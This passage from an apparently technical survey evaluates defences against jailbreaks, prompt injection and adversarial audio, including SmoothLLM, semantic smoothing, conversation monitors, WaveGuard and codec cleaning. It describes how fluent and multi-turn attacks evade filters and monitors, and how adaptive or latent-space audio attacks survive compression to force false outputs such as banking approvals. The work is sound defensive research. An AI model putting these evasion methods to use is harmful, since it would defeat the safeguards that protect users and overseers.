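*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on Vicuna, a perplexity filter caught all 150 of the paper's PAIR prompts but none of the prompts from two other fluent attacks. It is odd for a perplexity filter to stop any fluent requests, so PAIR's prompts may be less statistically ordinary than they look to a reader. This gives some support to the audit's decision to class PAIR with GCG, which seemed hard to defend from the definitions alone, but it also makes PAIR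 a poor stand-in for fluent requests in general.

The same experiments show that optimised strings don't always stop working when random typos are added. SmoothLLM caught 99.7% of the successful GCG prompts on Vicuna, but 62% on GPT-3.5 and 11% on GPT-4o-mini. GCG requires access to a model's internals, so attackers usually compute suffixes on an open model and try them on closed ones. A suffix that still works on a different model may depend less on its exact characters, though Candogan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

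### Semantic smoothing and self-denoising

Random typos don't disrupt a request written as a story, so Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) reworded the prompt instead in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. Their method makes several copies of a prompt and rewrites each in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, swapping in synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. The chat model answers every copy, and a vote decides whether to refuse. A small network, trained on attacks and harmless prompts, chooses the rewrites for each input.

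The table shows attack success on Vicuna for 50 harmful requests. The AutoDAN attack starts from hand-written jailbreaks and improves them by repeated variation and selection. The last column measures how well the defended model follows harmless instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
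| SmoothLLM | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% |
| Semantic smoothing | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Summarising was the most effective single rewrite. It left both fluent attacks succeeding 28% of the time, whereas spelling correction left them at 50% or more. Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can drop the fictional setting that misled the model. A summary that kept every detail would therefore be a less useful defence.

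Erase-and-Check did best against the fluent attacks, even though its theorem doesn't cover them. The erasing probably contributed little, because the procedure also runs its safety filter on the full prompt, and a filter can recognise a harmful story without any tokens being erased. The low score for following instructions suggests that the filter also rejected many harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on harmless prompts falls as the procedure erases more tokens, because the filter then checks more versions of each prompt and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

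These figures make all the defences look somewhat better than they are. Ji and colleagues generated the attacks against undefended Vicuna, where every one succeeded, so changing the wording could only lower the success rate. When they ran the attack searches against the defended system instead, 34% of PAIR attempts and 42% of AutoDAN attempts still succeeded against semantic smoothing, compared with 76% and 90% without a defence.

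Ji and colleagues also found that when Vicuna paraphrased requests with GCG suffixes, it often turned the suffix into a readable instruction, for example to answer in the style of a poem or a piece of test code. The researchers showed people two such paraphrases and one of the model's answers to the original prompts. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some suffixes that look like gibberish may therefore work partly by changing how the request is framed, at least on Vicuna.

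Self-denoising hides random words in the input, has the same model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the model's answers to several filled-in copies. Its main purpose was to protect classifiers. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) reports that it improved accuracy on AG-News under DeepWordBug's misspellings by 19.7% over the next best method, while accuracy on unattacked news fell by 1.2%. The paper also reports better resistance to jailbreaks, but gives no certified guarantee against them.

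### The 2026 audit and its predictions

Pratap and colleagues designed *Breaking the Assumptions* to find out whether defences fail against fluent requests, and why. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including forums, code repositories and research papers. They ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, first without a defence and then with each defence in turn. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled the responses, and three people checked a sample of the labels.

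Before looking at the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defence and what the data should look like if fluent requests break that assumption.

| Defence | Assumption | Prediction if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters disable the attack | Success stays level or rises |
| Erase-and-Check | Erasing the end of the prompt exposes a harmful request | Success is the same however much the defence erases |
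| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks the attack but keeps harmless requests intact | Success stays level or rises |
| Self-denoising | Filling in hidden words washes the attack out | Results depend on the model, with added noise |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are statistically unusual | Almost no detections |
| Conversation monitor | Suspicion builds up as an attack proceeds | Alarms come rarely or late |

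The next table gives attack success for the five defences the audit tested on single prompts. The last row averages only the two models that complied with at least one of the prompts without a defence.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoising | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
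| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% | 32% | 36% | 11% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% | 62.5% | 28% | 52% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of six | 13.33% | 15.17% | 13.16% | 16.00% | 10.66% | 11.53% |
| Phi-4 and Granite | 40% | 43.5% | 31.5% | 47.3% | 32% | 31.5% |

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no defence gave consistent protection, and they trace each failure to the assumption behind the defence. SmoothLLM adds typos to break an adversarial suffix and Erase-and-Check tries to remove it, but a role-play has no such suffix.

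With Erase-and-Check, success was 13.16% whether the defence could erase 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The 50% setting corresponded to 198 tokens on average. The erased versions of any one prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, so erasing never exposed anything hidden in the full prompt.

Semantic smoothing tries to remove the attack while keeping the prompt's meaning, which is impossible when the meaning itself is the attack. Self-denoising has a similar problem because it hides 30% of the words, but the other 70% of a persona prompt largely determine what is missing, so a model that fills the gaps well will rebuild the attack. The perplexity filter detected no attacks in 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, because the prompts were at least as predictable as ordinary text.

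### How far the audit's numbers support its reading

The strongest evidence for broken assumptions comes from cases where the audit observed the mechanism directly, and the differences in success rate are much weaker evidence. A filter that never fires can't be helping, and erasing more text can't help if success doesn't depend on how much the defence erases.

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so for two thirds of the data a defence could only do harm or make no difference. Even a perfect defence could have improved the mean by only 13.33 points. Some of the predictions were easy to fulfil for the same reason. Undefended rates ranged from 0% to 56%, so results would depend on the model with almost any defence.

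There are also clear signs that success rates varied for reasons unrelated to the defences. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither should make a model answer something it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with Erase-and-Check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. But by a simple test, chance alone would produce a jump from 0 to 11 successes in 100 less than once in a thousand times, so the runs may have differed in some other way too.

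The perplexity filter gives a measure of this variation because it detected nothing on Phi-4 and Granite, yet attack success averaged 31.5% with it and 40% without a defence. Erase-and-Check did exactly as well as the filter, and self-denoising did slightly worse. DeepSeek's figure of 1.2% is six successes in 500 records, which cover the same 100 prompts at five thresholds. Six isn't a multiple of five, so at least one prompt must have had different outcomes at different thresholds.

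However, according to the audit, a rule based on token ratios filtered 803 of the 3,000 records, which is hard to reconcile with a detector that never fired. If the rule blocked some of those prompts, that could explain why Phi-4's rate fell from 24% to 11%, but not why Gemma's rate rose.

The account of Erase-and-Check is similarly puzzling. The defence should reject a prompt as soon as its filter flags any erased version. Yet in 283 records every erased version was unsafe, and 91 of these were successful jailbreaks that the defence missed. Either "unsafe" doesn't mean that the filter flagged the version, or the audit's version of the defence differs from the original.

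Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make models less safe. Their main example is Phi-4, whose rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. They suggest that random typos disturb the surface patterns that the model learned to refuse. This is plausible because when Jain and colleagues split tokens at random, Vicuna complied with 11% of plain harmful requests instead of 6%.

The statistics are less convincing. The audit reports a p-value of about 0.03 for Phi-4's increase but doesn't correct for making 30 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result that extreme in 30. Phi-4's rate also fell by almost as much with the perplexity filter. The audit counts 11 of 30 cases in which a defence raised the success rate. In seven of them, the model started at 0%, so a single success counts as an increase. Five of those seven involve the two defences that can only block.

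### The exception of Granite under self-denoising

Granite's jailbreak rate fell from 56% to 28% with self-denoising. This drop is too large to dismiss as chance, since its p-value stays well below 0.01 after correction for the 30 comparisons. Errors don't obviously explain it either. The rates exclude the 43 self-denoising runs, out of 600, that ended in an error. If these were spread evenly over the models, counting Granite's share as jailbreaks would raise its rate only to about 33%.

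Granite probably benefits from the hiding and filling in of words rather than from the vote, because semantic smoothing also votes over seven copies and Granite's rate rose slightly under that defence. Pratap and colleagues suggest that hiding 30% of the words sometimes removes enough of the role-play for Granite to refuse. This fits Ji and colleagues' observation that summaries work by dropping the fictional setting. If Granite fills the gaps loosely, its version of the prompt may be closer to a plain harmful request. Each model fills the gaps itself, which could explain why Phi-4 didn't benefit.

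Alternatively, the rewritten prompts may have lost the harmful request, so that Granite answered a different, harmless question. That would lower attack success, but the defence would also damage ordinary prompts. Comparing the rewritten prompts with the originals would help settle this. Testing harmless prompts would also help, but the audit didn't measure how its defences affect them.

In the audit, none of the five input defences produced a large improvement on both of the models that needed one, but this doesn't show that fluent requests defeat every such defence. Ji and colleagues found much greater benefits from semantic smoothing, and the choice of prompts may explain the disagreement. PAIR and AutoDAN fit their wording to one target model, so a rewrite can undo some of that fitting. Public prompts have usually worked for many people on different models, so one more change of wording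 may matter less. Developers are also most likely to have seen public prompts, which may be why four of the models refused them all.

### Attacks spread over several turns

The audit tested its sixth defence, the conversation monitor, on a different kind of attack, in which the attacker splits a harmful goal into four polite messages. After each message $i$, the monitor assigns a score $\ell_i$, which is positive if the message looks more like an attack than like normal use. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

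$$G_i=\max(0,\ G_{i-1}+\ell_i)$$

The monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a set limit. For example, if four messages score −1, 0.5, −1 and 0.5, the total goes 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, because it cannot fall below zero, and never comes near a limit of 3. The rule is the best possible in a precise mathematical sense, but only if scores tend to rise once an attack begins, and polite messages break that assumption.

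Of 6,000 monitored conversations, 42.1% ended in a jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 12.1% of these and in 15.1% of the conversations without a jailbreak, so an alarm did not indicate a successful attack. DeepSeek, which had refused every individual prompt, was jailbroken in 75.7% of the conversations.

The 42.1% doesn't show that this was the worst defence, because the earlier figures come from different attacks and the audit has no multi-turn results without the monitor. The test may also underestimate how well monitoring works in general. Half of the conversations used a scorer that only looks for keywords, which polite messages can easily avoid, and the overall figures combine its results with those of a scorer based on a language model. Pratap and colleagues also chose the running total themselves, because the published monitor doesn't specify one. That monitor had a success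 rate of 93% in its original test, which used a different set of split-up requests.

### Detectors of meaning and of the model's reaction

If the harm is in a text's meaning, a defence can try to judge that meaning, most simply by asking a language model whether the text contains an attack. Shi and colleagues had Gemini check the retrieved email for hidden instructions. Gemini 1.5 Pro detected between 98.7% and 100% of the attacks, whether they used random-looking tokens or fluent text, and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless emails. A perplexity filter had caught none of the fluent attacks.

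How well such checks work depends heavily on the model that does the judging. Candogan and colleagues asked chat models to check their own responses. Vicuna caught 23% of successful GCG prompts and 6% of successful PAIR prompts. GPT-4o-mini caught 90% and 81%, but it also flagged 25% to 35% of harmless prompts. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a model trained to moderate unsafe content flagged 31% of harmless emails on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% on Flash. They think this happened because the harmless emails were spam, which resembles the content the moderation model had learned to flag. They recommend training a classifier specifically on prompt injections.

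Candogan and colleagues' own detector ignores the wording and looks at how the chat model reacts. For a harmless prompt, the model usually has one or two strong candidates for the first token of its answer. After an attack, the probability is spread over more candidates. The detector takes the probabilities $p_{ij}$ of the 50 most likely candidates at each of the first five positions and converts them into

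$$h_{ij}=-\log p_{ij}$$

A standard classifier then uses these 250 numbers to detect whether the prompt is an attack. The table compares this defence with SmoothLLM on prompts that had jailbroken Vicuna. The fourth attack, PAP, rewrites a harmful request as a persuasive argument.

| Detector | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP | False alarms on two harmless datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 99.7% | 32.3% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 12.5% and 46.1% |
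| Output probabilities | 99.0% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 84.0% | 12.5% and 11.7% |

The new detector performed much more evenly across levels, probably because both kinds of attack make the model's first words less certain. But it had trained on examples of all four attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The closest evidence is its result on PAP, which supplied only five training examples, though the test contained just 25 PAP prompts. The detector also flagged about one harmless prompt in eight, which would be a nuisance in practice.

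Classifiers trained on the wording of prompts can still miss attacks made at other levels. The word-based detectors that Kushnerov and colleagues tested, for example, missed most of the heavily disguised prompts. Training the chat model itself to refuse harmful requests written by people can also fail to protect it against optimised strings. After Jain and colleagues trained Alpaca this way, its compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but it was still 95% when a GCG suffix was attached.

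Adaptive attacks are a problem for these defences too. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three attacks each. In 16 of the 24 combinations, an attack that took the defence into account did at least as well as one that didn't.

The defence that held up best in those tests uses a separate model, which is given only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, not the attacker's text, and checks whether the two fit together. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini tries to send an email, the check can stop it, whether the malicious instruction was gibberish or good English. The check helps less when the attacker's goal is close to what the user requested, for example when the user asks Gemini to forward work emails and the attacker changes only the address. It also doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks, because there the harmful answer is what the user asked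 for.

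## Cleaning and compressing sound against waveform and codec-level attacks

Recorded sound contains a lot of detail that a listener doesn't need in order to follow the words, and waveform attacks usually alter this detail. A defender can therefore filter or compress a recording before the model receives it, which may remove the attack while leaving the speech intelligible. This does nothing against attacks through wording or voice, since a good codec preserves both. In a fluent jailbreak, the wording that misleads the model also carries the request, so a defence can't remove the attack and keep the request.

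### MP3 and inaudible detail

The simplest cleaning methods discard detail indiscriminately. Resampling drops some samples and fills the gaps by interpolation, which removes high frequencies. Filtering quietens frequencies outside the main range of the voice. MP3 compression is more selective because it uses a model of human hearing to discard sounds that people wouldn't notice. An attacker who wants a change to be inaudible has to hide it mostly among those same sounds.

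The loudness of an added change $\delta$ relative to a recording $x$ is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

A lower signal-to-noise ratio means a louder attack relative to the speech. At 20 dB the speech has ten times the amplitude of the adversarial change, and at 6 dB about twice.

Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues (2020), in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition*, measured how much MP3 helps using character error rate, which is like word error rate but counts characters. Their attack changed a recogniser's acoustic features, which they then converted back into sound. The error rate was 17.8% on ordinary speech and 70.5% on the attacked features. Conversion to sound lowered it to 62.2%, and MP3 compression lowered it further to 57.4%. MP3 therefore removed 4.8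 points of error, less than the conversion removed as a side effect. The added noise was also louder than the speech in most of the recordings, so this is a poor test of whether MP3 removes noise that people can't hear.

MP3 compression made ordinary noise more harmful, raising the character error rate from 32.7% to 51.2% with white noise at 10 dB. Compression also damages the speech a little, which causes more errors when noise already makes the speech hard to recognise.

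Before this test, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) had already described attacks that still produced the chosen transcript after MP3 compression, though the change had to be about 15 dB louder, or more than five times the amplitude. MP3 has no useful gradient to show which changes would improve the attack, so Carlini and Wagner compressed the sound at each step and calculated the next change as if compression had left the sound unaltered. Individual steps were often wrong, but on average they improved the attack.

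### WaveGuard's comparison of transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used cleaning to detect attacks instead of repairing them. WaveGuard transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after a transformation $g$, and raises an alarm if the transcripts $C(x)$ and $C(g(x))$ differ by more than a threshold $t$:

$$d\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big)>t$$

The distance $d$ is the character error rate between the transcripts from before and after the transformation. Ordinary speech should produce nearly the same transcript both times, whereas a finely tuned attack may stop working after the transformation.

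They tested five transformations. Three are simple: resampling, filtering and rounding each sample to fewer bits. The other two rebuild the sound from a description of the speech. One converts it to a Mel spectrogram, which records how loud each band of frequencies is over time, with the bands spaced roughly as people hear pitch. This discards the phase, the exact timing of each wave, so the program has to estimate the phase when it turns the spectrogram back into sound. The other, linear predictive coding, treats each sample as a weighted sum of earlier ones plus a remainder:

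$$x(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}a_k\,x(n-k)+e(n)$$

The weights $a_k$ approximate the shape of the vocal tract, which determines the speech sound. The method keeps the weights and replaces the remainder $e(n)$ with random noise.

Against attackers who didn't know about WaveGuard, all five worked almost perfectly on targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular false transcript. Attacks that aimed only to spoil the transcript were harder to detect, with 83% to 92% of recordings classified correctly.

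The adaptive attacker had to find a change that produced the false transcript both before and after the transformation. The table gives the detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, when the attacker could change each sample by at most 500 on a scale from −32,768 to 32,767. The last column gives the average peak change at which the attack reduced detection to guessing or worse.

| Transformation | AUROC, unaware attacker | AUROC, adaptive attacker | Change that defeated it |
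|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 92 |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | 215 |
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | 342 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2,461 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.94 | 2,167 |

Fooling an undefended recogniser took a change of 81, so filtering added almost nothing to the change an attacker needed. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the two transcripts of an attacked recording agreed even better than those of an ordinary one. Defeating the methods that rebuild speech took a clearly audible change, more than six times as large as for any simple method. To defeat them, the attacker has to change features that help determine which speech sounds a person hears.

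The test covered only 100 recordings and one older recogniser, but other work supports the result. In *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021), an adaptive attacker could produce only changes that people could clearly hear, which the researchers checked with a listening test. Cleaning can therefore be worthwhile even when an attacker gets past it, provided that people are listening, which is not the case when a voice agent answers calls automatically.

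### Random noise and a vote on each word

Smoothing by vote is harder for speech recognition than for classification, because there are so many possible transcripts. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so no transcript could get a majority. They aligned the transcripts of 16 noisy copies and chose the word at each position by vote. They also trained the recogniser on noisy speech, since it has to transcribe noisy copies.

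The table gives word error rates for DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser. The attacks in the middle columns were designed only to make the transcript wrong. The last column gives the signal-to-noise ratio at which a targeted attack produced nearly all of the attacker's chosen sentence. Attacks on the smoothed models were adaptive and averaged their search over 16 noisy copies.

| Defence | No attack | Attack at 35 dB | Attack at 25 dB | Targeted attack succeeds at |
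|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 | 9% | 59% | 79% | 16 dB |
| Smoothing, with training | 14% | 34% | 60% | 8 dB |

At 27 dB the speech has 22 times the amplitude of the change, and at 8 dB only two and a half times, so smoothing forced the targeted attacker to make a very obvious noise. The middle columns don't support Olivier and Raj's conclusion that their strongest defence is robust to every attack that uses inaudible noise. They consider noise hard to hear when the speech-to-noise ratio is above roughly 20 to 25 dB, yet a change at 35 dB still raised the smoothed model's error rate from 14% to 34%. Their conclusion fits targeted attacks much better than attempts to make the transcript useless.

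### AudioPure

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, removed the added noise again before the model received the sound. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic audio by removing a little noise at a time. Their defence, AudioPure, begins by mixing random noise $z$ into the attacked recording:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,z$$

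A smaller $\bar\alpha$ means more noise. The random noise drowns out the attack, and the diffusion model then removes both and fills in plausible speech.

The task was to recognise a spoken digit, which is much easier than transcribing a sentence. The next table gives accuracy under two adaptive attacks with 100 search steps. One could change each audio sample by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other was limited only in the total change, so it could concentrate the change in a few places.

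| Defence | No attack | Limit per sample | Limit on total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Five simple filters | 99% to 100% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% |
| AudioPure on the waveform | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Diffusion on the spectrogram | 99% | 71% | 49% |

Wu and colleagues say in their summary that the simple filters keep at most 4% accuracy. One filter kept 6% against the shortest search, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

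The adversarially trained model did worse when the limit changed, because it was trained only on attacks with a limit per sample. AudioPure didn't depend on examples of attacks and did equally well under both limits. The same kind of cleaning worked much less well on the spectrogram than on the waveform, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because a spectrogram holds less information. This doesn't contradict the WaveGuard result, because WaveGuard turned the spectrogram back into sound before transcribing it.

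The right amount of added noise depends on the size of the attack. With a short search, one step of noise kept accuracy at 94% when the attack's limit was 0.002, but accuracy fell to 0% at 0.016. Five steps kept it at 84% and 69% for the same two limits. A defender who doesn't know how large the attack will be has to choose between protecting against large changes and preserving the speech.

Wu and colleagues could also prove the answer correct on 40% of clips for a total change of up to 0.25, using 100,000 noisy copies per clip. That limit is close to the total change from moving each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second clip by 0.002, which is $0.002\sqrt{16000}\approx0.253$. A larger share of clips, 84%, survived the attacks, but the certified version used much more noise and recognised only 45% of clips even without an attack.

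A certificate for full transcripts is much less practical. Olivier and Raj prove that if noisy copies stay within a chosen word error rate of some sentence with probability $p$, the same holds more than half the time after any total change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amplitude of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their larger noise setting, $\sigma=0.02$, and $p=0.99$, $R$ is about 0.047. Spread evenly over a ten-second recording, that is roughly 0.0001 per sample, a twentieth of the limit in the AudioPure tests. The defender would have to transcribe each recording tens of thousands of times to establish even this, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible.

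### Rounds of quantisation in a neural codec

Neural codecs discard detail through residual vector quantisation, in which each round uses a new codebook to correct the error left by the previous round. The number of rounds determines whether a small change survives.

For example, a toy codec might use single numbers instead of vectors. Its first codebook holds 0, 0.5 and 1, its second holds −0.2, 0 and 0.2, and its third holds −0.05, 0 and 0.05. Suppose a clean recording has the feature 0.82, and an attacker can move it to 0.86 or 0.91.

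| Rounds used | Clean, 0.82 | Small change, 0.86 | Larger change, 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Three | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Two rounds remove the small change completely, but a third brings it back because finer codebooks copy fine changes. One round removes both changes but reproduces the clean sound badly. The larger change crosses a boundary between codebook entries, so two rounds increase the difference from 0.09 to 0.20. An attacker who knows where the boundaries are can exploit this.

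In a University of Southern California study, Prescott and colleagues passed audio through three neural codecs before two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, transcribed it. They compared these codecs with MP3 and with Opus, a conventional codec common in internet calls. The attack changed each waveform sample by at most 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was designed without taking the codec into account. The table gives word error rates over 1,000 recordings.

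| Defence | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| DAC | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| EnCodec | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Mimi | 8.94% | 5.17% |

Without an attack or a codec, the error rates were 5.25% for Whisper and 3.94% for wav2vec 2.0. Random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes left these rates almost unchanged, so the attack's damage came from how the changes were chosen, not from their loudness.

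MP3 halved Whisper's error rate but considerably increased wav2vec 2.0's. The attack had added only about six points to wav2vec 2.0's error rate, so MP3 had little to repair, and it compressed the audio severely, at 8 kilobits per second (kbps), its lowest setting. Andronic and colleagues had used 24 kbps. The other codecs ran at about 4.5 kbps. The neural codecs reproduced the speech much better at these low rates, which probably explains much of their advantage.

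Prescott and colleagues then varied the number of rounds from 2 to 32. Under this attack, an intermediate number worked best for several combinations of codec and recogniser. Too few rounds damaged the speech, and too many preserved the attack, much as in the toy codec. A defender could easily take that intermediate number as a recommended setting.

### An attack that models the quantiser

The best depth largely disappeared when the attacker properly accounted for the codec. Small changes to a feature usually leave the chosen codebook entry the same, so a search has no direction to follow. The usual remedy, which Carlini and Wagner used on MP3, is to calculate the next step as if the codec changed nothing.

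With EnCodec in front of Whisper, this attack produced a suspiciously low word error rate of 7.10%, although the attacker knew about the codec and could change each sample by up to five times as much as before. The earlier attacker, with neither advantage, had produced 10.53%. Prescott and colleagues found that the attack's search had made very little progress, so the low error rate mostly reflected a weak attack.

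Their stronger attack replaces the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. If $r$ is the vector to be matched and $e_j$ is an entry in the codebook, its weight is

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(-\lVert r-e_\ell\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

In the toy codec, moving the feature from 0.86 towards 0.91 now gradually shifts weight from −0.2 to 0 in the second codebook, so the search gets a signal as it approaches a boundary. The attack lowers $\tau$ as it proceeds, which brings the average closer to the single entry that the real codec would choose. The final test uses the real codec.

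This attack caused far more errors at small and medium depths. The middle depths mostly lost their advantage, and adding rounds often reduced errors or made no difference, although DAC in front of Whisper was an exception. The apparent best depth had therefore depended on an attacker who ignored the codec. These results may still overstate how well the defence works, because Prescott and colleagues used one fixed schedule for lowering $\tau$ without tuning it for each codec. They also tested only attacks meant to spoil a transcript, so the results don't show how hard it is to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence when a neural codec processes the audio first.

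### CodecAttack and changes in the latent space

An attacker can also start from the features that a codec keeps. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, May 2026) presents such an attack, CodecAttack, which changes the latent features of a recording inside EnCodec and decodes the result into an ordinary sound file. The victim's system then compresses the file with a different codec, such as Opus, before an audio language model receives it. During the search, the attack repeatedly passes the sound through Opus at varying bitrates to find changes that survive compression.

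The attack was meant to make the model output an exact phrase, such as a false approval from a banking agent, a recommendation to hire a job candidate or a verdict that a song was not made by AI. Across three models, success averaged 85.5% after Opus compression at moderate bitrates, but it varied widely. At the main attack setting and these bitrates, the attack produced the music verdicts almost every time, but it produced the banking phrases on only 40% to 48% of recordings for the model Audio Flamingo 3. When the job candidates spoke Mandarin instead of English, success on the model Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 84% to 21%.

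Roh and colleagues tested whether the latent space mattered by building a waveform attack with the same compression-aware training and about the same signal-to-noise ratio as their latent-space attack. They ran both attacks on Qwen2-Audio, using 50 recordings of banking requests.

| Opus bitrate | Latent attack | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| 24 kbps | 44% | 18% |
| 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
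| 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| 192 kbps | 88% | 26% |

The latent attack also succeeded on 74% to 90% of recordings after MP3 compression at 64 kbps or more, compared with 22% to 24% for the waveform attack, although the latent attack's training had used only Opus.

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. The latent attack put 88.4% of its energy below 4 kHz, where codecs use most of their bits, compared with 70.1% for the waveform attack. This concentration comes largely from EnCodec's decoder. When the researchers changed EnCodec's latent features at random, about 92% of the energy still fell below 4 kHz. The attack's search then moved more of the energy below 400 Hz, the range that codecs preserve most accurately. Within any one frequency range, Opus preserved both kinds of change equally well.

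### How much the latent space explains

Roh and colleagues call both the latent space and compression-aware training "load-bearing", which fits their evidence better than the stronger claim they draw from the matched comparison. They claim that an attack's robustness to codecs comes from the space in which it makes its changes and not from the method of search. The second half of that claim is contradicted by their ablation, in which they trained the latent attack without compression. The attack then succeeded on every music recording when the sound was left uncompressed, but on none at Opus bitrates of 32 kbps or below. With compression-aware training, success at those bitrates reached up to 60%.

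The matched comparison is also weak evidence that compression defeated the waveform attack. If it had, the attack's success rate should have risen as compression became lighter, but the rate stayed between 22% and 26% from 64 to 192 kbps, even though Opus at 192 kbps changes speech very little. Lowering the bitrate from 192 to 32 kbps removed 43% of the latent attack's successes and 38% of the waveform attack's, so compression did about the same relative damage to both. Much of the gap between them probably existed before compression, perhaps because searching in the latent space is a better way to find a working attack at this loudness.

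The energy figures fit this reading too. The waveform attack had 70% of its energy in the range that codecs preserve, so frequency alone seems unlikely to explain a success rate less than a third as high. A waveform attack confined to frequencies below 4 kHz would separate the effect of frequency from that of the latent space.

The codec in the victim's system also matters. After compression with AAC, another common format, the latent attack on banking requests succeeded at most 2% of the time on two of the models but 54% to 66% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni. Attacks hidden in music survived AAC better than those in English speech. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the bass in music, which they say makes AAC tolerate more low-frequency noise and so preserve more of the attack. Mandarin speech doesn't fit this explanation. On Qwen2-Audio, most of the few attacks that worked in Mandarin survived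 AAC at 96 kbps or more, while nearly all of those in English interviews failed.

These attacks are also loud. The matched comparison used a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, so the speech had only about twice the amplitude of the change. In one set of 19 music recordings, the change was on average slightly louder than the music. The banking requests stayed intelligible, but a listener would probably notice that something was wrong. The attacker also needs full access to the target model, and an attack built for one model didn't work on the others.

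Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that an attack could survive MP3 compression, a result Roh and colleagues overlook when they write that no earlier attack had been shown to survive codec compression. Roh and colleagues show that attacks can survive a range of codecs and bitrates, even when the attacker doesn't know exactly which one the victim uses.

### Attacks on speech tokenisers

Many audio language models convert sound into speech tokens or similar features, and an attacker can target this step without knowing the rest of the system. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack. It makes small changes to the waveform, chosen to push several publicly available speech encoders' representations of the speech as far as possible from the original, while a model of hearing limits how noticeable the changes are.

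On English recordings of one speaker, the attack raised the average word error rate over nine recognisers from 2.5% to 61.3%. Two of the nine used encoders that the attack had trained against, and both had error rates above 100%. The other seven averaged about 41%, which is the better measure of how well the attack transfers. Random noise at a similar level produced an average of 3.4% over all nine.

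The attack changed 99.88% of the tokens from one tokeniser, while random noise of equal energy changed 56.12% and was harmless. In text, the number of extra tokens was a good guide to how much a character edit damaged Laya. For speech tokens, the direction of the change seems to matter more than the number of tokens changed, since many different tokens can represent nearly the same sound.

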